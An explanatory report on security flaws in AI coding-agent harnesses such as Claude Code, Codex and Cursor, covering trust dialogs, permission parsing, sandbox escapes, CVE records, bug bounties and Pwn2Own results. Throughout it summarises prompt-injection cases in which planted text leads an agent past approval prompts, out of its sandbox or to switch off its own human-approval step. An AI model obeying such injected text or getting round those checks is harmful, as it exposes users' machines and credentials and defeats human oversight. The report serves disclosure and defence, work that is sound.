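# How vulnerabilities in AI agent harnesses are disclosed and patched

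## What is an agent harness, and how does a flaw in it differ from a flaw in the model?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around it, which supplies tools, permissions, sandboxing, memory and configuration, and turns the model's output into actions such as editing a file or running a program. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot are coding agents, which work on a programmer's files, often on the programmer's own computer. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." Some engineers call the harness a scaffold. It is different from an evaluation harness, which Anthropic defines as the infrastructure that runs tests of a model and grades the results.

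Harnesses contain security flaws, as all software does. Researchers report them, makers fix them, and public databases list many of them under standard identifiers. Most of this process carries over unchanged from other software. The model is unusual because an attacker can influence it with text alone, and it may respond differently to the same text each time. How a failure is fixed, and whether anyone can check that the fix worked, therefore depends on whether the failure comes from the model or from the code around it.

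### From request to result

When a developer opens a project in Claude Code and types "run the tests", the harness must check whether the user trusts the project before it handles the request. A project folder can carry its own settings, including rules that let certain commands run without the user's approval, and if the developer downloaded the project from a stranger, a stranger may have written those rules. Claude Code therefore shows a trust dialog, which asks for the user's consent before the harness acts on the files and settings of a newly opened project. According to Anthropic, project rules that grant capabilities take effect only after the user accepts, while rules that restrict the agent apply regardless. The dialog should guarantee that the settings it covers give the project no power over the machine until the user agrees.

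The harness then assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes: standing instructions, the available tools, a description of the sandbox, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In this example, it names the shell tool and the command `npm test`, a common way to run a JavaScript project's tests. The command has not run yet, because the model cannot start programs. It can only request the command, which the harness may or may not run.

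That choice is made by the permission system, the harness code that decides whether an action runs, is refused or needs the user's approval. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule. In Manual mode, if no rule covers the command, Claude Code shows the developer the description "Run the test suite" and the exact command, and asks for approval. The developer can approve once, approve all later commands of the same form, or refuse. The permission system should guarantee that a command which needs approval never runs without it. Anthropic says the rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code allows.

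Keeping that guarantee is hard because the harness has to parse a command the way the operating system will. One shell line can join several commands, so Claude Code splits such lines and requires every part to pass. If it cannot fully parse a line, it prompts the user. Even so, Anthropic warns that a rule about a shell command matches the command's text and is not a security boundary around the program itself.

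After approval, the tool runner executes the command. It should run exactly what the user approved, so nothing may change between the check and the action. For example, when one of Claude Code's file tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved.

However, a developer who approves `npm test` is approving only the command's name. The command runs whatever code the project's test files contain, and few developers read all of it first. The sandbox, an operating-system boundary, limits which files, processes and network addresses that code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that test runners and package managers inherit the limits of the command that started them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine can by default write only within the active workspace and has no network access.

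The permission system and the sandbox also fail separately. According to University of Vermont guidance updated in August 2026, Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox whatever the command does. If a script opens a file by itself, a permission rule against reading that file will not stop it, but a sandbox can.

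Neither Codex nor Claude Code sandboxes everything. Many agents connect to outside tools and data, such as issue trackers, databases and browsers, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

Finally the harness collects the test output, appends it to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. A larger request takes many passes through the loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* breaks "fix the failing tests" into running the suite, reading the errors, searching for the relevant files, reading them, editing them and running the suite again. Each tool call is another point at which the checks can fail.

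An agent may run unattended in continuous integration (CI), where automated builds and tests run whenever programmers change the code. Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which suits this use, never shows the trust dialog. For CI, OpenAI describes a Codex configuration that never asks for approval and only lets the agent read files. With no person to answer questions, the harness has to rely entirely on preset rules and the sandbox to restrict the agent.

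### Steering a model and crossing a boundary

Test output, documentation files and code comments come from the project rather than the user, while web pages and replies from MCP tools come from outside the project. Any of them can carry a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

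The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database as a command. Database engineers found a real fix, which is to send the command and the data separately so that the engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in the prompt at once. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

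In a coding agent, those safeguards are part of the harness. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, separates what an attacker gets a model to decide from what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. Rashidi argues that a well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and that a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the execution layer blocks the action.

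However, a harness can work as designed and still allow harm, because a useful harness has to permit some actions. An agent with permission to edit code can write bad code at an attacker's suggestion without any check failing. In that case, the failure is in the model. In a harness flaw, a command runs without the approval it required, or a process writes to a location the sandbox should have blocked.

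The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with prizes for working attacks, made the same distinction in their rules for coding agents. Rashidi reports that an entry had to exploit a vulnerability within the agent during common use. The rules excluded jailbreaks, "prompt outputs that do not cross security boundaries", and attacks that work only after a user has switched the protections off.

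### Two kinds of repair

An engineer can usually trace a harness flaw to specific code, such as a rule that matched text it should not have. The engineer corrects the code, adds a test that feeds in the same input and confirms that the harness now asks for approval or refuses, and releases the fix under a new version number. Anyone can then tell from the version whether an installation has the fix. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026), a database record for one Claude Code flaw, lists all versions before 2.0.72 as affected and 2.0.72 as fixed. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* urges developers to treat the harness "like standard software that requires unit and integration testing".

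To address a flaw in the model, its maker can mark outside text as data, add a detector for suspicious content, or train the model to give the user's instructions priority. David C treats all of these as ways to make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model obeys a certain kind of injected instruction once in 100 attempts, and retraining cuts this to once in 1,000. An attacker with 500 independent attempts had a 99% chance of at least one success before retraining (1 − 0.99^500) and still has about a 39% chance afterwards (1 − 0.999^500). The improvement is large, but no model version can be named as the one that fixed the problem, and a new wording of the attack may bring the old rate back.

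Model changes do have the practical advantage that they can reach users without any action on their part, because Codex sends its prompts over the network to a model on a server. A corrected harness has to be delivered to each user's machine.

Both kinds of repair apply to a permission system whose reviewer is a model. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, and a separate classifier model reviews most actions instead of the user. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and examined five commercial agents. They found deterministic enforcement in 12 of the proposals and judged it more predictable than a model-based guardrail, which an attacker can adapt to. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to use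 an automatic reviewer that gave them little insight or control.

If an automatic reviewer approves a harmful command, the permission system has failed, but the fix is probabilistic. Engineers can still test the code around the reviewer in the ordinary way. For example, OpenAI specifies that an action does not run if the review times out or the harness cannot parse the reviewer's answer, and an engineer can check both cases directly.

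Many harness flaws do no harm until a model makes a request that triggers them. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) describes a command-parsing error that let an untrusted command bypass Claude Code's confirmation prompt, and adds that a reliable attack required untrusted content in the text the model read. The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* required the user to run Claude Code on a malicious project that contained a prompt injection. A better-trained model makes such attacks less likely to start, but only a patch to the harness removes the flaw.

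Other flaws can be exploited without involving the model. The one in GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* requires an unprivileged user on the same computer and a privileged user who runs one of Claude Code's own commands, so training the model better would not prevent an attack.

A practical way to tell a harness flaw from a model flaw is to assume the worst possible output from the model and ask whether the harness code should still have prevented harm. In the command-parsing case, the code should have done so but didn't, so the flaw belongs to the harness, even though an attack on it would begin with a prompt injection.

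### The ordinary life of a vulnerability

The finder of a vulnerability normally first reports it privately to the maker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then publishes it once a fix exists or an agreed period ends. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list the usual elements of this process, including a reasonable attempt to notify the maker, an embargo while the maker works on a fix and a coordinated publication date. The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, does not require any particular disclosure policy.

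The next step is triage, in which the maker tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition includes conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the decision depends on what the maker promised. For a harness, that promise is its threat model, a statement of which attackers, inputs and user choices the product should withstand.

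Triage usually also covers severity, which the industry rates from 0 to 10 using CVSS, a scoring system based on a set of standard judgments. For the command-parsing flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) records an attack that can come over a network, has low complexity, needs no privileges, requires only passive user involvement, and has a high impact on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which results in a score of 8.7, or "High". None of these judgments measures how readily a model follows injected text. The score also depends on the CVSS version. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) gives one Claude Code flaw 7.1 under version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3.

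The maker then writes a fix and releases it, often before the advisory comes out. The advisory is a notice that identifies the flaw, the affected versions and the fixed version. It commonly credits the finder too. For example, Anthropic's advisory on the command-parsing flaw credits NVIDIA's AI Red Team.

A CVE ID gives the flaw one public name that security teams and scanners can use to identify it. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign IDs within a stated scope, can assign one. For many products, the CNA is the maker. The CNA may assign the ID while the flaw is still secret, but the full CVE record comes later because the CVE Program does not allow the record to be the first public disclosure. The record must name at least one affected product, state the type of vulnerability and link to a public reference, often the advisory. Once a CNA has disclosed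 an ID that it assigned, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

Other databases copy the information quickly. At 19:33 UTC on February 3, 2026, GitHub finished reviewing the flaw fixed in version 2.0.72, according to OSV. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its entry less than two hours later.

Installing the fix is the last step, and its timing varies between machines. The advisory for that flaw said that users with standard automatic updates already had the fix, and advised those who update by hand to install the latest version. Each installation therefore has its own exposure window, which runs from when others can use the flaw until that copy receives the fix.

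## What kinds of harness flaw have been made public?

Most of what outsiders know about harness flaws comes from advisories, and makers differ in how many they publish. Most of the examples here come from Claude Code, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more than its competitors. A maker that fixes its flaws without publishing a notice may have just as many. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 advisories that OpenClaw, an open-source general-purpose agent, published between January 31 and May 15, 2026, nearly six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), which covers the period to April 15, links a late wave of 247 advisories to a maturing disclosure process and a growing community of researchers.

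Advisories are therefore better evidence of how harnesses fail than of how often they fail. It helps to sort them by which of the harness's guarantees failed.

### One advisory, line by line

Anthropic disclosed CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in Claude Code, on October 3, 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which is only a few sentences long.

The first sentence attributes the flaw to a bug in the trust dialog that allowed Claude Code to run a project's code before the user had accepted. This tells readers which guarantee failed, but not which part of the harness was faulty or what kind of project file could carry an attack. Omitting these details protects people who have not updated, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the fix was complete.

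The advisory's second sentence gives a single condition, that the user must start Claude Code in an untrusted directory. When an attack depends on prompt injection, Anthropic's advisories usually add that the attacker must get untrusted content into the model's context. This advisory has no such condition, and the code ran before the user had accepted the dialog, so the model most likely played no part.

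The fixed version, 1.0.111, must have come out before the advisory, because Anthropic states that users with automatic updates will already have it. The advisory does not give that version's release date or the first affected version. GCVE's *GHSA-4FGQ-FPQ9-MR3G* (2025), a copy of GitHub's machine-readable advisory, marks the flaw as introduced in version 0. That value can mean that every earlier version has the flaw, or that nobody has established where it began. Readers therefore cannot tell how long the flaw existed or how long the fix had been available.

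The advisory credits a researcher by their username on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive vulnerability reports. It does not give the date of the report. According to the official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), GitHub reserved the ID as the CVE Numbering Authority on September 17, so Anthropic probably knew of the flaw by that date, 16 days before publication. The record lists the source of the discovery as "UNKNOWN" and omits the credit.

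The severity rating appears in several databases but comes from few assessors. GitLab lists 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, and the CVE record has GitHub's score of 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, repeats GitHub's score without adding its own assessment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to the CVE record that a successful attack would have total technical impact and that CISA knew of no exploitation. CISA made that assessment within seven hours of publication, and the record contains no later one.

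The last field is the weakness type, from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software mistakes. Here it is CWE-94, code injection. Readers can't tell from the weakness type alone which safeguard failed. GitLab lists the same type for CVE-2025-58764, the command-parsing error, which defeated the approval prompt rather than the trust dialog.

### Action before the user grants trust

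Several other Claude Code flaws took effect before the user had answered the trust dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) describes one in which Claude Code sent requests before it showed the dialog, and a malicious project's settings could direct those requests to an attacker. The requests could include the user's API key, which gives access to Anthropic's models. As with CVE-2025-59536, the victim only had to start Claude Code in the attacker's project.

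OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes CVE-2026-33068, in which Claude Code read the permission mode from a project's settings before determining whether to show the trust dialog. A project could therefore suppress the dialog and put the user in a permissive mode they hadn't chosen. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 (High).

GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a harness that read a file inside the project to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder, without validating the file's contents. An attacker could bypass the trust dialog and run code immediately, but had to know or guess a folder the victim had already trusted. GitLab does give a first affected version here, 2.1.63, so that release seems to have introduced the flaw. Like CVE-2026-33068, the flaw let a project's own files influence whether the project was trusted.

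Some flaws of this kind affect far fewer people. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) also concerns project code that ran before the user accepted the dialog, but only on machines with version 3.0 or later of the JavaScript package manager Yarn.

Google's Gemini CLI had a related problem in CI. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), it automatically trusted the folder it ran in. Anyone who proposes a change to a public project can put files in that folder, so a workflow that reviewed such proposals could run an outsider's code. This looks more like a design choice than a mistake. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI instead loads a project's settings in CI only if someone has marked the folder as trusted. Google warned that existing workflows would lose those settings until their owners did so.

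Google's advisory also covers a separate flaw: a mode that automatically approves actions ignored the user's list of permitted commands. An attacker needs a prompt injection to exploit it. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists a single CVE ID, CVE-2026-12537, for the whole advisory, so counting CVE IDs can understate the number of flaws.

Cursor's support for Claude Code's configuration format added another set of project files that Cursor needed to treat as untrusted. Cursor could run commands that a project defined in a Claude Code settings file without asking the user to approve them specifically. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists both a malicious project and a file created by the agent as ways to exploit this.

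### Commands that the permission system misread

Claude Code lets some commands run without approval because they only read files. To do this safely, it must determine from a command's text what the shell will do. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes an error in parsing certain shell syntax that let an attacker get arbitrary code past the read-only check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes an error in parsing the syntax of ZSH, a common shell, that let a command write files outside the working folder without a prompt. It affected only people who used ZSH. As with CVE-2025-58764, exploiting either flaw required untrusted content in the model's context. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) describes another parsing error in the read-only check, which allowed writes to arbitrary files on the host system.

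Such errors recur because shells have many rarely used features. OpenClaw has had them too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* places 77 of 470 advisories in the component that decides which commands may run, and attributes these to the mistaken assumption that software can judge a command's safety from its text. Cursor has acknowledged the same weakness in its own list of permitted commands, calling it "best-effort, not a security boundary" in *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), published by HiddenLayer, a security company that had reported a flaw.

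The dates of these advisories don't reliably show when the flaws were fixed. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-66032 in version 1.0.93, before it fixed CVE-2025-58764 in version 1.0.105. But it disclosed CVE-2025-58764 first, in September 2025, and didn't disclose CVE-2025-66032 until December, at least 12 weeks after releasing the fix.

### Wrong paths and generous defaults

A harness can parse a command correctly and still fail to identify which file it will touch. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) describes such a flaw in Claude Code, which should have confined file access to the working folder but compared only the beginning of each path instead of resolving the full location. A folder named `project-old` therefore counted as being inside one named `project`. An attack needed a folder with such a name, or a way to create one, as well as untrusted content in the model's context. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794*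 (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 7.7 (High) under CVSS 4.0 and 9.1 (Critical) under version 3.

Cursor made a different comparison error. It protected certain sensitive files by name, but its check was case-sensitive even on computers with case-insensitive file systems. According to Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* (2025), a prompt injection could therefore lead the agent to modify a protected file and, as a result, run an attacker's code. Cursor fixed CVE-2025-59944 in version 1.7.

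The flaw that GitLab lists as CVE-2025-55284 came from Claude Code's default list of commands considered safe enough to run without asking, which was too broad. An attacker who could inject text could have a file read and its contents sent over the network without the user's confirmation. Every check worked as written, so a test that only confirmed that the harness followed its list would have passed. When Anthropic disclosed the flaw in August 2025, it had already forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, so it could state that current users were unaffected.

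Rules that users write themselves can fail too. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* includes a low-severity flaw that bypassed deny rules.

### Safeguards within the model's reach

Amazon's Strands Agents is an open-source kit for building agents. Its shell tool asks a human operator to approve each command, but Amazon disclosed in *CVE-2026-18733* (AWS, 2026) that the model could turn off this approval step through one of the tool's inputs. An injected instruction could therefore lead the model to run commands without human approval. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0.

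Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed the same kind of weakness in a tool that runs Python code. Here the model could reach the setting through another tool. From version 0.8.5, the Python tool reads the setting only from the operator's environment, so the model can no longer supply it. Amazon advised anyone who could not upgrade to remove one of the two tools, to keep the Python tool away from agents that process untrusted content, and to run such agents in isolation.

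Amazon issued two more Strands bulletins in the same four weeks about inputs that the model should not have controlled. In AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), the model could change a network setting on a tool that was supposed to send credentials only to approved hosts. In AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), it could set the field that was the only thing separating different customers' stored memories. In all four cases, the code trusted the model as much as it trusted the operator.

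Much less information is public about the GitHub Copilot flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) contains a one-sentence description from Microsoft, which attributes the flaw to command injection that lets an attacker run code locally. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, a summary by a cloud security company, adds that Copilot could modify project files, including a settings file, without the user's approval, and that an attacker could exploit this through prompt injection. Microsoft's description does not indicate that an approval safeguard was involved. The title of MITRE's record names Copilot, but the only affected product it lists is Visual Studio 2022, which Microsoft fixed in version 17.14.12.

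Flaws in MCP components are hard to assign to either the harness or the services it connects to. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 CVEs of this kind. Geordie AI describes a Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-61591, that let an untrusted MCP server impersonate another and return malicious commands. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in Context7, an MCP server that gives coding agents documentation on programming libraries. Context7 passed on custom instructions without sanitising them, so an attacker could use them to steer any connected agent. The faulty code was in the server, but the damage depended on what each agent's harness let the model do.

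### Sandbox boundaries

A sandbox should confine an agent's commands regardless of what the model requests, but two products let the model influence the sandbox's boundary. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), OpenAI's Codex could treat a folder named by the model as the area where commands may write, even if that folder was outside the one where the user started the session. The flaw did not affect the block on network access. OpenAI fixed it in September 2025 by basing the boundary on the user's starting folder. Nine months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-50548* described nearly the same mistake in Cursor, with a severity score of 9.3, compared with 8.0 for Codex. The higher score does not show that Cursor's flaw was worse, because the two scores use different versions of CVSS, and only the Codex score assumes that the attacker needs some existing privileges and the user's participation.

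Other escapes depend on a process outside the sandbox that acts on files from inside it. Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox, but it also writes files from its own process, which is not sandboxed. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and Claude Code's own process would later follow the link and write outside the workspace. Neither part could do this by itself, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the flaw.

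GitLab lists a score of 10 out of 10 for this flaw, while GitHub's score in MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) is 7.7. GitLab's score, under CVSS 3.1, reflects the assumption that the attack requires no user interaction and affects more than the vulnerable component. GitHub's, under CVSS 4.0, reflects the assumption that the user is passively involved and other systems are unaffected. A security team that immediately patches only Critical flaws would patch this one immediately if it relied on GitLab's score, but not if it relied on GitHub's.

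Cursor also mishandled links. Before writing a file, it checked that the target's true location was inside the workspace. If it couldn't determine that location, it used the original path and wrote the file without approval, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026). When a check can't be completed, the harness should block the action, as Codex does when its automatic reviewer times out.

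Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, creates similar openings because it can run commands specified in its settings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes Cursor's failure to protect those settings properly. An agent influenced by a prompt injection could change them from inside the sandbox, and Git would later run the attacker's commands outside it. CVE-2026-55607, a flaw in how Claude Code handled Git worktrees (extra working copies of a project), could also let code run outside the sandbox. GitLab lists it as present from version 2.1.38 until the fix in 2.1.163.

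### Old weaknesses, and the model's part in them

The table shows which of the main flaws can be exploited only if an attacker's text has led the model to make a particular request. Scores are CVSS 3.1 unless marked otherwise.

| Flaw | What failed | Fixed in | Score and where listed | Persuaded model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Trust dialog | 1.0.111 | 8.8, GitLab | No |
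| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | Trust dialog | 2.0.65 | 6.3, GitLab | No |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-33068 | Trust dialog | 2.1.53 | 7.7 (4.0), OSV | Not to skip the dialog |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-40068 | Trust dialog | 2.1.84 | 8.8, GitLab | No |
| Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 | Folder trust and command list | 0.39.1 | 10.0, OSV | Only for the command list |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-48124 | Approval of project commands | 3.0.0 | 8.5 (4.0), Lutra Security | No |
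| Claude Code, CVE-2025-58764 | Command parsing | 1.0.105 | 9.8, GitLab | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032 | Command parsing | 1.0.93 | 8.8, GitLab | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24053 | Command parsing | 2.0.74 | 8.8, GitLab | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-54794 | Path comparison | 0.2.111 | 9.1, GitLab | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-55284 | Default permissions | 1.0.4 | 7.5, GitLab | Yes |
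| Strands Agents, CVE-2026-78379 | Operator approval | 0.8.5 | 9.2 (4.0), GCVE | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Approval of file changes | Visual Studio 17.14.12 | 7.8, MITRE | Yes |
| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | Sandbox boundary | 0.39.0 | 8.0, GitLab | Yes, or a mistaken one |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50548 | Sandbox boundary | 3.0 | 9.3 (4.0), NVD | Yes |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | Sandbox boundary | 3.0 | 9.3 (4.0), Lutra Security | Yes |
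| Cursor, CVE-2026-26268 | Sandbox boundary | 2.5 | 8.1, MITRE | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 | Sandbox boundary | 2.1.64 | 10.0, GitLab | Yes |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | Sandbox boundary | 2.1.163 | 8.8, GitLab | Yes |

The flaws in the table that don't require the attacker to persuade the model all involve a harness that let a project's files take effect too early. Those files affect the harness directly, so testing the model with hostile text would not reveal the problem. Later in a session, the attacker usually needs the model to make a request that the harness then mishandles. CVE-2026-46406, which lets one user of a shared computer attack another, is an exception. GitLab traces it partly to a file that Claude Code wrote at a predictable location.

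Most of these weaknesses long predate AI agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many high-severity harness failures are classical operating-system and software problems, such as unsafe links, path errors and exposed credentials, which agents accelerate by chaining tools. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) supports this with 295 GitHub advisories on packages related to language models. Traditional injection weaknesses dominated, and no weakness specific to language models emerged.

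Users' reports support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) assigned 521 weakness labels to Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw, and 35.3% of the labels concerned access control. It classifies many of the reports as falling between conventional security problems and failures specific to agents. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) attributes only 10% of the bugs it studied in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to the model's logic and behaviour, and 21.4% to errors in interfaces and integration. But it covers bugs of every kind, so its figures are weak evidence about security flaws.

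The labels may also make harness flaws look more familiar than they are. CVE-2025-58764, for example, is labelled as code injection, which doesn't indicate that a reliable attack had to go through the model. The CWE catalogue has few types specific to AI, and cataloguers seldom use them. By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the type for prompts that fail to separate outside text from a developer's instructions. Microsoft applied another AI-specific type, faulty validation of AI output, to a Copilot flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2025-62453*. Amazon used CWE-1427 for CVE-2026-78379, but its engineers fixed that flaw by moving a setting to where the model could not reach it, without changing any prompt.

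## Who finds the flaws, and how do reports reach the maker?

The finders credited in advisories include an individual with a HackerOne username, the security company HiddenLayer, and NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Some finders sell protection against the problems they report. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which announces a flaw in four makers' agents, also says that customers of two AIR products were not affected. This commercial interest gives a company a reason to choose a memorable name and emphasise the largest possible number of victims, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

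Credits provide little information about two other sources of discoveries. One is the makers' own staff, who can find and fix a flaw with no outsider to credit. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ken Williams of Broadcom described organisations that found flaws internally, then had outsiders report the same flaws months later.

Researchers also use AI to find flaws. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) is an account by a researcher who helped handle the contest's AI entries. Every team the researcher asked had used a language model in its work, if only to write up or translate its findings. Many had used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false positives at that stage.

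Some harnesses' code is also easier for finders to read than others'. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of Codex and Gemini CLI, while Anthropic distributes Claude Code in a compressed form that is hard to follow. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Within hours, the security company Adversa reported that Claude Code could ignore a user's deny rules in some circumstances.

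The leaked Claude Code source let outsiders, including attackers, read the permission checks directly instead of inferring them from the program's behaviour. But researchers had already found errors in its path comparison and command parsing in 2025, and the leaked code became less useful as Anthropic released new versions. One quick discovery is not enough to tell whether the leak led to many more.

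### Terms and payments

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older vulnerability disclosure programme to new reports and directed finders to its bug bounty on HackerOne. The older programme's terms did not mention payment. Under the bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, requires a working demonstration, and pays once for several flaws that share an underlying cause. A report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation can earn $100.

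Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a fix. It says it supports finders' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. The terms refer finders to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but set no date after which they may publish without Anthropic's agreement. Anthropic's promise not to take legal action covers only people who follow the policy, so a finder who publishes without confirmation gives up some protection.

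Under the older terms, Anthropic committed to making its best efforts to confirm its plan for a fix "within an established timeline". The bounty terms do not include this commitment.

In the bounty terms, Anthropic also announces a wider project to fix flaws that bypass Claude Code's approval prompt for commands. It still accepts reports of such flaws, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the project will fix the flaw. One thorough repair may well be better than a series of small ones, but someone who reports a new bypass may receive nothing, and Anthropic may publish fewer individual advisories about a part of the harness that has failed repeatedly.

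A finder must also choose the right channel. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's responses from this bounty and gives a separate email address for them. OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety.

Payments for similar reports vary widely. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google $1,337 for reports that a prompt injection could expose secrets when their agents ran in automated workflows, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, which cites the finder's own timeline. Anthropic had rated its flaw 9.4 (Critical). These figures are second-hand, although The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* also reports that the companies paid and then kept quiet about the flaws. Finders can sometimes earn far more in contests.

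### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to makers, ran the Pwn2Own Berlin contest from May 14 to 16, 2026, with a new category for coding agents. Each attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). The table gives the outcomes from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and the two later days' results.

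| Day | Target | Team | Outcome | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Codex | Viettel Cyber Security | Failed in the time allowed | None |
| 1 | Codex | Compass Security | New flaw | $40,000 |
| 1 | Codex | Doyensec | Flaw the maker already knew | $10,000 |
| 1 | Claude Code | Viettel Cyber Security | Flaw the maker already knew | $20,000 |
| 2 | Claude Desktop | Summoning Team | Previously known flaw | $10,000 |
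| 2 | Cursor | Viettel Cyber Security | New flaw | $30,000 |
| 2 | Codex | Summoning Team | New flaw | $20,000 |
| 2 | Cursor | Compass Security | New flaw | $15,000 |
| 3 | Codex | Ikotas Labs | New flaw | $20,000 |
| 3 | Claude Code | Compass Security | Same flaw as an earlier entry | $20,000 |
| 3 | Claude Code | Out Of Bounds | Previously disclosed flaw | $20,000 |

Ten of the 11 attempts worked and earned $205,000 in total, about 16% of the contest's total of $1,298,250. Five of the ten were collisions, the organisers' term for successful attacks that rely on a flaw someone has already reported. All four successful attacks on Anthropic's products were collisions.

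A collision with a flaw the maker already knew about is evidence of a delay between report and repair, because the attack could only work on stage if the flaw was still unfixed in the version under test. Both Codex and Claude Code had such collisions on the first day. Anthropic had also acknowledged unfinished work on its approval prompt a week earlier, but the results do not show whether any contestant used a flaw of that kind.

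Collisions are much weaker evidence of the size of a backlog. OpenAI or Anthropic might have received the earlier report months before the contest or only a few days before, and might already have been testing a fix. The four collisions may also involve fewer than four unfixed flaws. When Compass Security attacked Claude Code on the third day, Childs recorded a collision with a previous attempt. Both earlier attempts on Anthropic's products had used known flaws, so one unfixed flaw may account for more than one row of the table.

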